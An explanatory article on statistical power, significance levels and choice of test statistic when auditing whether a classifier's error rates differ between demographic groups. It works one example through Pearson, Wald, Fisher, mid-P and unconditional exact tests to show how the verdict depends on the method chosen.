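# Statistical power, significance levels and test statistics when testing whether a classifier's error rates differ between demographic groups

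## What is being tested, and how a test can go wrong

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It might sort loan applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters, or patients by whether they probably have a disease. Every classifier makes mistakes, and it may make them more often for one demographic group than for another. To check, an auditor runs the classifier on a sample of cases whose true categories are known, counts the mistakes in each group and compares the two error rates. A statistical test then helps the auditor decide whether the difference is larger than chance would readily produce.

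The sample stands in for a target population, such as all loan applicants in a lender's area of operation. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) advises auditors to define this population before anything else. The true gap is the difference between two groups' error rates in the whole population, and the observed gap is the difference in the sample. The auditor wants to learn about the true gap but can measure only the observed one.

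### Counting errors by group

An error rate is the share of cases that a classifier gets wrong, either among all the cases in a group or among those of one true class. When the classes are positive and negative, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels negative, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that it labels positive.

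The best-known dispute over these rates concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of rearrest. As *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) recounts, the news organisation ProPublica treated scores of 5 and above as "high risk". With that cutoff, the FPR, the share of defendants labelled high risk among those the police did not rearrest, was almost twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. The FNR, the share labelled low risk among those the police did rearrest, was higher for white defendants.

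The following sections use a smaller example, an audit of a classifier on 300 truly positive cases, 200 from group A and 100 from group B. The classifier wrongly labelled 10 of the group A cases and 12 of the group B cases as negative.

| | Classified negative (wrong) | Classified positive (right) | Truly positive cases | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |
| Group B | 12 | 88 | 100 | 12% |

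The observed gap is 7 percentage points. The table omits truly negative cases because they cannot become false negatives, and including them in the denominator could hide the gap. Suppose the auditor had tested 1,000 people from each group to find these positive cases. The classifier would have made 1.0 false negatives per hundred people tested in group A and 1.2 in group B. These figures are close only because group B had half as many truly positive people; the classifier missed those people at more than twice the rate in group A. Dividing by truly positive cases alone keeps the frequency of the condition from affecting the comparison. For the same reason, the FPR uses only truly negative cases.

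One drawback is that only 300 of the 2,000 people in that imagined audit provide any information about the FNR. The FPR and FNR are also easy to confuse, even for specialists. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) at one point describes the FPR as a count of negative classifications among truly positive cases, which is the FNR. The denominator is worth checking whenever a paper reports either rate.

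### Why a sample shows a gap when the true rates are equal

Suppose the classifier's true FNR is 8% in both groups, so the true gap is zero. A sample like the one above would then contain, on average, 16 errors in group A and 8 in group B. Actual samples vary around those averages, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 50 heads. The number of errors in each group follows a binomial distribution, which describes the number of "successes" in a fixed number of independent trials. Under this distribution, the two observed rates will be equal in only about 6 samples out of 100. In the other 94 the auditor will see a gap, and in about half of those group B will look worse off.

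The standard error measures how large these accidental gaps tend to be. It is the typical distance between an estimate and its true value over repeated samples, and here it is about 3.3 percentage points. A classifier with no true gap would often show an observed gap of 2 or 3 points.

Sampling noise exaggerates differences between groups more when the groups are smaller and more numerous. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 100 groups, with a true accuracy of exactly 80% in every group. With 50 people per group, the standard error of each group's accuracy is about 5.7 points, so the measured accuracies would vary visibly on a chart even though the true ones are equal. They then computed ordinary 95% uncertainty intervals for the variance between groups. In 1,000 repetitions, none of these intervals contained the true value of zero, while intervals corrected for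 sampling noise contained it 99.7% of the time.

The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict income from US census records and compared its true positive rate (one minus the FNR) across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated definite differences, but the corrected intervals included zero.

### The null hypothesis and the p-value

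The null hypothesis is the statement that a test is designed to reject. In the example, the null hypothesis is that the true FNR is the same in groups A and B. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, write the null hypothesis as H₀: ε₁ = ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the groups' error rates.

The tester next computes a test statistic, a single number that grows as the data move away from what the null hypothesis predicts. An obvious choice is the observed gap divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the null hypothesis is true. In the example, it is the share of samples that would give a test statistic at least as large as the one from the real audit, if the tester repeatedly drew 200 truly positive cases from group A and 100 from group B in a population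 where the two FNRs are equal.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation assumes everything in the statistical model as well as the null hypothesis, including that sampling was random and that nobody selected the analysis for its result. Textbook definitions tend to omit this condition. A small p-value is therefore a sign that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The two FNRs may differ, or the auditor may have taken group B's cases from a single clinic with poor equipment.

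What counts as "at least as extreme" depends on whether the test is two-sided or one-sided. A two-sided test counts large gaps in either direction, so an equally large gap with group A faring worse would be as much evidence against equality as the observed one. A one-sided test counts only gaps in a direction that the tester named beforehand. If that direction is a higher FNR in group B, the null hypothesis is that group B's true FNR is no higher than group A's. The one-sided test rejects more easily in the chosen direction. At the customary 0.05 level, and with a statistic that follows the normal curve, it requires a gap of about 1.64 standard errors, while the two-sided test requires about 1.96.

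That advantage is legitimate only if the auditor chose the direction before seeing the data. An auditor who sees that group B has the higher rate and then runs a one-sided test in that direction would have tested the opposite direction if group A's rate had been higher, so the nominal 5% risk of rejecting a true null hypothesis becomes 10%.

### False alarms and misses

The significance level, or alpha, is the probability the tester will tolerate of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, commonly 0.05. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below alpha. Greenland and colleagues stress that alpha is part of the design and should be set before the data are available, whereas the p-value is a result. One minus alpha is the confidence level, so an alpha of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence. The two terms are sometimes confused, as when Ivrissimtzis and colleagues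 set their "level of significance" at 0.95, which by the usual convention is a confidence level.

There are two possible truths and two possible verdicts.

| | Tester rejects the null hypothesis | Tester does not reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True gap is zero | False alarm (type I error), probability alpha | Correct, probability 1 − alpha |
| True gap is not zero | Correct detection, probability 1 − beta (power) | Miss (type II error), probability beta |

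In the example, a false alarm would mean concluding that the FNRs differ when the 7-point gap was due to chance in sampling. Some papers call this a "false positive", which is easy to confuse with the classifier's own false positives. A miss would mean failing to reject equality when the classifier's FNR really is higher for group B.

Power is the probability that a test detects a true gap of a stated size. For example, a test on groups of 200 and 100 cases has a certain power if the true FNRs are 5% and 12% (worked out in a later section), but much lower power if they are 5% and 6%. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) provides a real example of low power. It compares human reviewers' decisions with the recommendations of a system that advises whether a US health insurer should approve a treatment. Only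 920 cases had usable information on race, so the test had a power of 0.51 for a gap of 5 points, meaning it would miss a true gap of that size about half the time.

With a fixed sample and a fixed test, lowering alpha reduces false alarms but increases misses, because the observed gap must be larger to count as significant. The same trade-off arises without a test. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) simulated an organisation that intervenes whenever the observed gap looks large. It intervened in 37% of the cases that did not warrant it and failed to act in 16% of those that did. A rule based only on the confidence interval lowered the first figure to 23% but raised the second to 45%. These percentages depend on the simulation's design, and the false alarms are unwarranted interventions rather than false rejections of the hypothesis that the gap is zero.

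Alpha is also only the nominal false-alarm rate. The real rate can be higher if the method does not suit the data, and simulation can check whether it is. *FairTree* (2026), which presents a method for finding groups on which a model performs badly, simulated data with no true difference between groups and counted how often each method reported one. The rate should have been close to 5%, but it was severely inflated for a competing method, SliceLine, in a setting tuned to make it more sensitive.

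### What a p-value is not

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the true gap in error rates is zero, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% probability that the classifier is fair. Calculating that probability would require knowing how common classifiers with no gap are to begin with.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 classifiers have no true gap in error rates, and that a test has 80% power to detect the gap in each of the other 100. At an alpha of 0.05, the tester would reject the null hypothesis for 45 of the 900 and 80 of the 100, so 36% of the 125 rejections would be false positives. If half of the 1,000 had a true gap, that proportion would be about 6% at the same alpha and power.

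The p-value also does not measure the size of the gap. Greenland and colleagues compare two experiments, one with a difference of 3 and a standard error of 1, the other with a difference of 12 and a standard error of 4. Both produce a p-value of 0.003. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the six principles in the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values, which include both warnings.

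The opposite mistake is to read a large p-value as proof that there is no discrimination. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, correctly points out that a test may fail to reject the null hypothesis because the sample is too small. But the survey also states that discrimination is present if the test rejects, which goes too far, because the rejection may be a false alarm or one of the other assumptions may be false. Even a real gap in error rates does not show what caused it.

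Experts make these mistakes too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals. In one study, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives a probability that it is true.

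### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range of values for the true gap that are reasonably compatible with the data. Greenland and colleagues explain it through testing. We compute a p-value for the hypothesis that the true gap is 0 points, then for 1 point, 2 points and so on, in both directions. The values with a p-value above 0.05 form the 95% interval.

A common shortcut, the Wald interval, takes the observed gap and goes 1.96 standard errors to each side. For the example, using each group's own error rate:

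Standard error = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points

95% interval = 7 ± 1.96 × 3.6 ≈ −0.05 to 14.05 points

The interval is centred on the estimate, and its width reflects the uncertainty. The width is more instructive here, because the data are compatible with practically no gap and also with a gap of 14 points, twice what the auditor observed. The interval only just includes zero, and a 90% interval would exclude it, running from about 1 to 13 points.

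The 95% describes the procedure, not the chance that a particular interval contains the true gap. If many auditors each drew a sample and computed a valid interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the gap. This is no easier to grasp than the p-value. In one study that Lytsy and colleagues review, about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers correctly judged all six statements about an interval to be false. Intervals do seem to help with one error. Among Australian students in the same review, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a test, compared with 13% when they saw it as an interval.

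In the insurance audit, Selvaraj and colleagues had 6,505 cases for comparing the sexes and found overall error rates of 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, with a 95% interval for the gap from −1.74 to 0.65 percentage points. The gap by race was almost the same size, with error rates of 6.7% for non-white and 7.3% for white patients, but the interval ran from −4.82 to 3.68. Neither gap was significant, but the data on sex rule out far more possible gaps than the data on race do, a difference that readers would miss if they saw only the significance results.

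### What the tester chooses

Much of this is up to the tester, starting with the measure. COMPAS looked worse for black defendants by FPR and worse for white defendants by FNR. There is arithmetic behind such conflicts. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relates the error rates to the prevalence p, the share of truly positive cases in a group, and to the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive classifications that are correct:

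FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the COMPAS data, the prevalence of reoffending was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Suppose a tool had a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35% in both groups. By the equation, its FPR must then be 36% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. With enough data, a test on the FPR would almost certainly reject equality, while tests on the PPV and FNR would have no difference to detect.

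*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses two null hypotheses. To certify a model, it tests whether the gap is exactly zero by checking whether zero lies in the confidence interval. To flag a group, it tests whether the gap is at most some tolerance, the largest true gap that the tester has decided in advance to accept. In the example, the 7-point gap is far from 0 but only 2 points above a tolerance of 5, so a tester could well reject the first hypothesis but not the second. Certifying a model because zero lies in the interval is also doubtful, since a smaller sample gives a wider interval and makes the test easier to pass.

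*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) defines a classifier as violating parity for a group if a given test statistic leads to rejection at a given alpha. The verdict therefore depends on both the statistic and alpha. A p-value of 0.03 leads to rejection at an alpha of 0.05 but not at 0.01. The next section shows that the example's p-value can fall above or below 0.05, depending on which of several standard formulas the tester uses for the statistic.

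Auditors who collect their own data also choose the sample size. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) kept alpha at 0.05 and raised the number of cases from about 950 to 4,500, and the test rejected equality for smaller and smaller gaps. Greenland and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two trials with the same observed difference of 3. With a standard error of 2, the p-value is 0.13. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many cases and lowers the p-value to 0.003.

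## How the choice of test statistic changes the verdict

In the example audit, the classifier made 10 errors and 190 correct classifications in group A, and 12 errors and 88 correct classifications in group B. Several standard methods can compute a p-value from this two-by-two table for the null hypothesis that the groups' true error rates are equal. At an alpha of 0.05, some of them reject the hypothesis and others do not.

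| Test | Two-sided p-value | Verdict at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-P, summing the less likely tables | 0.026 | Reject |
| Pearson's chi-squared, or pooled z-test | 0.028 | Reject |
| Likelihood-ratio (G) | 0.034 | Reject |
| Fisher's exact, summing the less likely tables | 0.035 | Reject |
| Mid-P, doubling one tail | 0.037 | Reject |
| Chi-squared with Yates's correction | 0.0503 | Do not reject |
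| Wald (unpooled z-test) | 0.052 | Do not reject |
| Fisher's exact, doubling one tail | 0.055 | Do not reject |

All eight would reject at an alpha of 0.10 and none would at 0.01. Raghavan and Kim report in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that US courts have used both the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test to judge whether employers' selection rates differ between groups, with cutoffs of 10%, 5% or 1%. With the example's counts, the choice of test would change the verdict only at 5%.

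These tests all assume that the cases are independent, meaning that an error on one case doesn't change the probability of an error on another. This assumption fails when two algorithms are tested on the same cases, so comparing them calls for McNemar's test, which a later section covers.

### Pearson's chi-squared test and the pooled z-test

Karl Pearson's test compares the observed counts with those we would expect if both groups had the same error rate. The best estimate of that common rate is the pooled rate, 22 errors in 300 cases, or 7.33%. Multiplying this rate by each group's size gives the expected number of errors in that group.

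| | Expected errors | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 14.67 | 185.33 |
| Group B | 7.33 | 92.67 |

The statistic takes the difference between each observed count O and its expected count E, squares it, divides by E and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 1.48 + 0.12 + 2.97 + 0.24 = 4.81

If the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, χ² approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Values of 3.84 or more occur 5% of the time, and values of 4.81 or more occur 2.8% of the time. More than 90% of the χ² total here comes from the two error cells, so how much evidence the table can provide depends far more on the number of errors than on the number of cases.

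The pooled two-proportion z-test looks different but is the same test. It divides the observed gap by a standard error that uses the pooled rate p̄:

z = gap / √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)] = 0.07 / 0.0319 = 2.19

The χ² statistic, 4.81, is the square of the z statistic, 2.19. The observed and expected tables have the same row and column totals, so all four counts differ from their expected values by the same amount, here 4.67. Putting that amount into the formula for χ² and simplifying gives z². The only practical difference is that z keeps the sign of the gap, so a tester can also use it for a one-sided test.

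*Equal Confusion Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) applies Pearson's test to a larger table, with a row for each demographic group and a column for each possible outcome: true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative. The null hypothesis is that the outcomes have the same distribution in every group. This requires equal error rates and equal shares of truly positive people, and a difference in those shares can dominate the result. In the imagined audit of 1,000 people from each group, 200 people in group A and 100 in group B were truly positive. That difference alone brings the statistic to at least 39, well above the 7.8 needed to reject at the 0.05 level, so the test would reject no matter how the classifier performed.

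After rejecting the null hypothesis, Gursoy and Kakadiaris check which cells deviate from their expected values. In this audit, that check would count false negatives among everyone tested, which hides the gap between the groups' FNRs for the reason given in the previous section.

### Pooled or unpooled variance

The Wald test replaces the pooled rate with each group's own error rate, p_A and p_B:

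z = gap / √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B] = 0.07 / 0.0360 = 1.95

This just misses the 1.96 needed for significance. The 95% interval in the previous section uses the same standard error, so it includes zero.

The argument for pooling is that a p-value is calculated assuming the null hypothesis is true, in which case both groups have the same error rate and all 300 cases can be used to estimate it. Not pooling keeps the test consistent with the Wald interval, which has to allow for gaps other than zero. Both methods give nearly the same answer in large samples if the true gap is small.

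When the groups are the same size, the unpooled standard error is never larger than the pooled one, so the Wald test rejects at least as easily as the pooled test. When the sizes differ, which test rejects more easily depends on which group has the higher error rate. In the example, the smaller group has the higher rate. That rate is harder to estimate because the group is smaller, and the Wald formula gives it a larger variance than the pooled formula does.

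Suppose we swap the rates, so that the classifier makes 24 errors on the 200 cases in group A (12%) and 5 on the 100 in group B (5%). The gap is still 7 points, but now the Wald test rejects (p = 0.027) and Pearson's test does not (p = 0.053). So when error rates are well below 50%, an auditor who uses the Wald test needs stronger evidence to flag a classifier that does badly on a minority than one that does badly on the majority. That seems undesirable in a fairness audit, and is a reason to prefer the pooled version when the groups differ much in size.

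### Two other approximations

The likelihood-ratio test, or G-test, compares how well two models explain the counts. One model has a separate error rate for each group, and the other has a single rate for both:

G = 2 Σ O × ln(O / E) = 4.52

The observed counts are about 9.6 times as probable with error rates of 5% and 12% as with a common rate of 7.33%. G is twice the natural logarithm of that ratio. In large samples, G follows the same chi-squared distribution as Pearson's statistic. The two statistics are usually close, and neither is consistently larger.

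Pearson's test, the Wald test and the G-test all use a smooth curve to approximate counts that move in whole steps. If there are 22 errors in total, group B can have 11 of them or 12, but nothing in between. Frank Yates proposed treating the observed 12 as the range from 11.5 to 12.5 and measuring the tail of the curve from 11.5. The formula, as in StatsDirect's *2 by 2 Chi-square Test*, subtracts half a unit from each difference:

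χ² = Σ (|O − E| − 0.5)² / E = 3.83

The threshold is 3.84, so shifting the counts by half a case is enough to reverse the result of Pearson's test. Yates's correction brings the chi-squared p-value closer to that of Fisher's exact test, so whether it helps depends on whether Fisher's test is a good standard.

### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test does without the curve. The tester takes all the totals in the table as given: 200 cases in group A, 100 in group B, 22 errors and 278 correct classifications. If the null hypothesis is true, every set of 22 cases is as likely as any other to be the set that the classifier got wrong. The probability that exactly k of the errors fall in group B is then

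P(k) = C(100, k) × C(200, 22 − k) / C(300, 22)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. It does not contain the common error rate, which the tester does not know. Fixing the total number of errors has eliminated it.

| Errors in group B, out of 22 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.75% |
| 3 | 2.27% |
| 4 to 11 | 94.21% |
| 12 (observed) | 1.86% |
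| 13 or more | 0.91% |

The one-sided p-value is the probability of 12 or more errors in group B, which is 2.77%. A two-sided p-value also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, and there are two conventions for doing this. One adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more likely than the observed one, which has a probability of 1.86%. This excludes the table with 3 errors in group B, which has a probability of 2.27%, but includes the tables with fewer errors. Those add 0.75% to the one-sided value, for a p-value of about 3.5%. The other convention doubles the one-sided value, which gives 5.5%.

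The two conventions support different conclusions. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, point out that people who reject equality nearly always go on to say which rate is higher. Rejecting at 0.05 with the doubled p-value always justifies that further claim at 0.025, but rejecting with the summed p-value may not. In the example, the one-sided p-value is 0.0277, so an auditor using the summed p-value could reject equality at 0.05 without having shown, at 0.025, that group B has the higher rate. Fay and Hunsberger therefore generally recommend doubling.

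According to Fay and Hunsberger, the standard Fisher routines in R and SAS mix the conventions by reporting the summed p-value next to a confidence interval from the doubling approach. The interval is for the odds ratio, which is one group's ratio of errors to correct classifications divided by the other group's. The odds ratio equals 1 when the error rates are equal. For the example, these routines would report a significant p-value of 0.035 but a 95% interval that includes 1.

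### Why Fisher's test raises too few false alarms

With 22 errors in total and an alpha of 0.05, a tester using the summed p-value rejects the null hypothesis if group B has at most 2 or at least 12 of the errors. If the null hypothesis is true, this happens 3.5% of the time. Adding the next table, with 3 errors in group B, would raise this false-alarm rate to 5.8%, above the 5% that Fisher's test allows. With the doubled p-value, the upper cutoff rises to 13 errors and the false-alarm rate is 1.7%.

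For every other total, the false-alarm rate also falls short of 5%, by an amount that depends on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The total number of errors would vary across repeated audits, so the overall false-alarm rate is a weighted average of these rates and is normally below 5% too. Such a test is called conservative, and it has less power, as a test with a lower alpha would.

The steps are largest in very small samples, where adding a case can reduce power. Fay and Hunsberger give the example of two groups of four cases, tested at a one-sided alpha of 0.025. The test rejects only for the most extreme table, with four errors in one group and none in the other. If the tester adds a fifth case to either group, the test still rejects only for the most extreme table, which is now less likely to occur.

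Fisher's test has a false-alarm rate of exactly alpha if a random number decides the verdict whenever the table is on the borderline. When Fay and Hunsberger apply this version to a comparison of 1 in 6 with 7 in 9, it rejects the null hypothesis 70.3% of the time. Hardly anyone would accept this in a real audit, because two researchers with identical data would reach different verdicts about 42% of the time.

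### The mid-P version

A simpler remedy is to count only half the probability of the observed table. In the example, this lowers the one-sided p-value from 2.77% to 1.84%. Doubling it gives 3.7%, and applying the same adjustment to the summed version gives 2.6%, so the test now rejects either way.

The mid-P test does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With 22 errors in total, it also rejects if group B has 3 of them, which raises its false-alarm rate for that total to 5.8%. For some other totals the rate is below 5%. StatsDirect's *Mid P* explains that exact methods align alpha with the maximum false-alarm rate, while mid-P methods try to align it with the mean.

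The violations appear to be small. Fay and Hunsberger review calculations by Hirji, Tan and Elashoff for 3,125 combinations of sample sizes and error rates, all with no true gap between the groups. Typically, in 90 to 95% of these combinations, the mid-P test had a false-alarm rate of 5% or less when run at a nominal 5% level.

*Statistics at Square One*, an introductory text from The BMJ, recommends the mid-P version. It notes that, in larger samples, Yates's correction gives roughly the conventional Fisher p-value, while the uncorrected chi-squared test gives roughly the mid-P value. The example fits this fairly well, since Yates's 0.050 is close to the doubled Fisher value of 0.055 and Pearson's 0.028 lies between the two mid-P values. Much of the disagreement in the first table is therefore about whether to count all or half of the observed table's probability.

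The p-values from different tests vary more in smaller samples. *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018) works through a table of 27 cases, with 9 successes out of 13 in one group and 4 out of 14 in the other. Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.035, and Yates's correction gives 0.084. Fisher's test gives 0.057 by summing the probabilities of all tables no more likely than the observed one, and 0.082 by doubling the one-sided p-value. The doubled mid-P value is 0.046.

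### Barnard's and Boschloo's unconditional tests

Fisher's test fixes the total number of errors at 22, which leaves only 23 ways to divide them between the two groups. An unconditional exact test lets the total vary, so it covers all 20,301 (201 × 101) tables that groups of 200 and 100 could produce. With more tables, the attainable false-alarm rates are much closer together, so the test can come closer to 5% without exceeding it.

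The difficulty is that the probability of each table now depends on the common error rate, θ, which is unknown. George Barnard's solution was to assume the worst:

p = the maximum, over all θ from 0 to 1, of P(T ≥ t)

Here t is the observed value of a statistic T, and the probability assumes that both groups have error rate θ. We rank all the tables by T, select those at least as extreme as the observed one, add up their probabilities for each value of θ, and take the largest total. No common error rate could give a higher probability, so the false-alarm rate cannot exceed alpha.

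T can be the observed gap, the pooled z or another statistic, and "Barnard's test" can mean any test of this kind or one particular version called CSM (convexity, symmetry and maximum). CSM builds its own ranking of the tables, starting with the most extreme and repeatedly adding whichever neighbouring table raises the p-value least. Fay and Hunsberger cite comparisons in which CSM had the highest average power of the unconditional tests examined, but its ranking is slow to compute. They also report that ranking by the pooled z can give much better power than ranking by the unpooled z when the groups differ in size.

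Boschloo's test uses the p-value from Fisher's test as T to rank the tables, then calculates how often a value that low would occur if the groups had equal error rates. Because Fisher's test is conservative, a p-value of 0.035 or less occurs at most 3.5% of the time, whatever the common error rate. If the ranking uses summed p-values, Boschloo's p-value for the example is therefore at most 0.035, and the test rejects equality. The same reasoning applies to any table, so Boschloo's test rejects whenever the corresponding Fisher's test does, and sometimes when Fisher's test does not.

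An unconditional test can give a much smaller p-value than Fisher's exact test. Lydersen cites a trial of epinephrine for children in cardiac arrest, in which 1 of 34 given a high dose and 7 of 34 given a standard dose were alive after 24 hours. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054, and an unconditional test with the pooled z statistic gives 0.028.

The worst-case θ is sometimes very implausible given the data, and it inflates the p-value needlessly. Berger and Boos suggested searching only within a confidence interval for θ and adding a small penalty, γ, for the chance that the interval misses the true value. In one of Lydersen's examples, with a γ of 0.0001, this lowers the p-value from 0.082 to 0.0499. An auditor who could choose γ after seeing the data would have another way to get the verdict they wanted.

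Unconditional tests can also behave oddly. Fay and Hunsberger use one based on the score statistic to compare 5 successes out of 9 with 7 out of 7, and get a p-value of 0.0496. If the second group is instead 8 out of 8, the observed gap is the same and the sample is larger, yet the p-value rises to 0.0510.

### Should the test fix the number of errors?

The row and column totals are called the table's margins, and using only tables with the observed margins is called conditioning on them. Statisticians have argued about whether to do this since the 1930s and 1940s. In Fisher's example, a woman claimed she could taste whether the milk had been poured into a cup before the tea. She knew that this was true of four of the eight cups and had to pick out four, so both sets of totals were fixed in advance. In an audit, the design may fix the number of cases in each group, but nothing fixes the number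 of errors, so another sample of 300 cases might contain 15 errors or 30.

The case for conditioning on the total number of errors does not depend on the design, though. The total carries very little information about how the errors divide between the groups, but it does indicate how informative the sample is. An audit with 2 errors can hardly reveal a difference, while one with 60 can reveal a good deal. Since ours produced 22, it seems reasonable to ask how surprising the division of those 22 is, and to ignore what might have happened in audits with more or fewer errors. Fay and Hunsberger cite a calculation by Chernoff that the total carries little information about the difference unless the true rates are very far apart.

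Yates defended this view in 1984, and most of the discussants of his paper agreed with him, including Barnard, who had first proposed the unconditional approach. In response to the complaint about power, Yates argued that Fisher's test looks weak because people insist on comparing p-values with a fixed level such as 0.05. If researchers reported the p-value instead, it would not matter that the test cannot reach exactly 5%.

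This is persuasive for describing the evidence in one sample, but less so for an auditor who must reach a verdict at an alpha set beforehand. If the false-alarm rate is 2 or 3%, the auditor is running a stricter test than announced and will miss true gaps as a result. Fisher's test also once had the advantage that people could calculate it by hand, but with computers this largely no longer matters for a single table.

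The mid-P version suits analysts who accept the argument for conditioning but want the actual type I error rate to be close to the nominal alpha. It keeps the total number of errors fixed and removes most of the conservatism. Fay and Hunsberger describe it as a good approximation to the more powerful unconditional tests.

### How much power Fisher's test gives up

Lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) give an example with true rates of 3% and 20%, an alpha of 0.05 and equal groups. Fisher's exact test needs 60 cases per group for 80% power, while Boschloo's test and the mid-P test each need 52. An auditor who chose Fisher's test would have to collect about 15% more cases for the same chance of detecting the gap.

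*An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (Baas, Racah and colleagues, 2025) computes power exactly from the binomial distribution for one-sided tests at an alpha of 0.025. Some of the results compare Fisher's test with an unconditional test that uses the pooled z statistic and the Berger–Boos adjustment.

| Group sizes | True rates | Power, Fisher's test | Power, unconditional test |
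|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1% and 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 50 and 50 | 1% and 15% | 64% | 81% |
| 150 and 150 | 1% and 7% | 70% | 80% |
| 150 and 150 | 30% and 46% | 79% | 82% |
| 240 and 60 | 1% and 9% | 72% | 80% |

With 150 cases per group, the loss is 3 points when the error rates are 30% and 46%, but 10 points when they are 1% and 7%. Auditors hope to find low error rates, which keep the number of errors small even with hundreds of cases. The largest loss Baas and colleagues found was 35 points, with groups of 16 and 4.

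That comparison was with their own test, which uses an optimisation program to select the set of tables with the highest average power while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below alpha. They chose the rates in this comparison so that their test would have at least 80% power, which may make Fisher's test look worse than it usually is. Averaged over all combinations of rates, Fisher's test had 9.8 points less power than theirs with 10 cases per group and 1.1 points less with 150.

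Research on employment discrimination has compared the same tests. A hiring procedure has adverse impact when it selects people from one group at a lower rate than people from another, so the data again form a two-by-two table. In *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, Collins and Morris (2008) compared the false-alarm rates and power of several statistics. The z-test did reasonably well except in extremely small samples. They advised against both Fisher's test and Yates's correction, which had false-alarm rates that were too low and substantially less power than the z-test. Every test had low power in small samples, so significance testing was of limited value there, whichever statistic was used.

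Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, found in simulations that the mid-P version outperformed the ordinary Fisher's test across a wide range of conditions typical of adverse-impact cases. The mid-P version controlled false alarms better than the z-test in very small samples but had slightly less power in some conditions. These results may not carry over exactly to an audit of rare errors, because selection rates are often higher than a good classifier's error rates.

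Researchers have been slow to move away from Fisher's test. Baas and colleagues searched a US registry of clinical trials in July 2026 and found that 25 to 30% of the analyses comparing two groups on binary or categorical outcomes, about 2,300 in all, used Fisher's test. Those trials had a median of 128 participants.

### Choosing by expected count and sample size

The usual rule is based on the expected counts, because the smooth curve is a poor approximation when they are small. Gursoy and Kakadiaris cite the statistician William Cochran's version, which requires an expected count of at least 5 in 80% of the cells and at least 1 in every cell. A two-by-two table has only four cells, so all four must have an expected count of at least 5. Guidance from the University of Vermont recommends Pearson's test if every expected count is at least 5, and says that Fisher's test performs well when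 they are smaller.

When errors are less common than correct classifications, the smallest expected count is the pooled error rate times the size of the smaller group. In the example it is 7.33, which meets the minimum of 5 for Pearson's test. The smaller group would need at least 69 cases to meet that minimum at the same pooled error rate, and at least 500 at a rate of 1%.

The threshold of 5 has little justification, and Cochran himself called it arbitrary. Computer comparisons of seven tests support a lower threshold, provided that the tester multiplies Pearson's statistic by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of cases. Egon Pearson, Karl's son, proposed this adjustment. The suggested policy is to use the adjusted statistic if every expected count is at least 1, and otherwise Fisher's test with the summed p-value. This policy gave more power than Cochran's rule. In the example, the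 adjustment only raises the p-value from 0.028 to 0.029.

Other advice is based on sample size and can lead to the opposite verdict. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Fisher's Exact Test* recommends Fisher's test whenever there are fewer than 1,000 cases in total, and the example has 300. An auditor who followed this advice and used the doubled p-value would not reject equality, while one who followed the Vermont guidance would. According to DCI Consulting, a firm that advises employers, the US agency that checks federal contractors for discrimination uses Fisher's test much more narrowly, when there are fewer than 30 people in the sample and fewer than 5 in each subgroup.

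Specialists in these tests mostly favour the mid-P or unconditional versions in small samples. Baas and colleagues recommend their own test for up to about 300 cases in total, beyond which it takes more than about two hours to compute. For larger samples they recommend the mid-P test if slightly too many false alarms are acceptable, and unconditional tests with the Berger–Boos adjustment otherwise. Fay and Hunsberger suggest unconditional tests for power, one-sided Fisher's tests for speed, and the mid-P version when a strict guarantee on the false-alarm rate is not vital.

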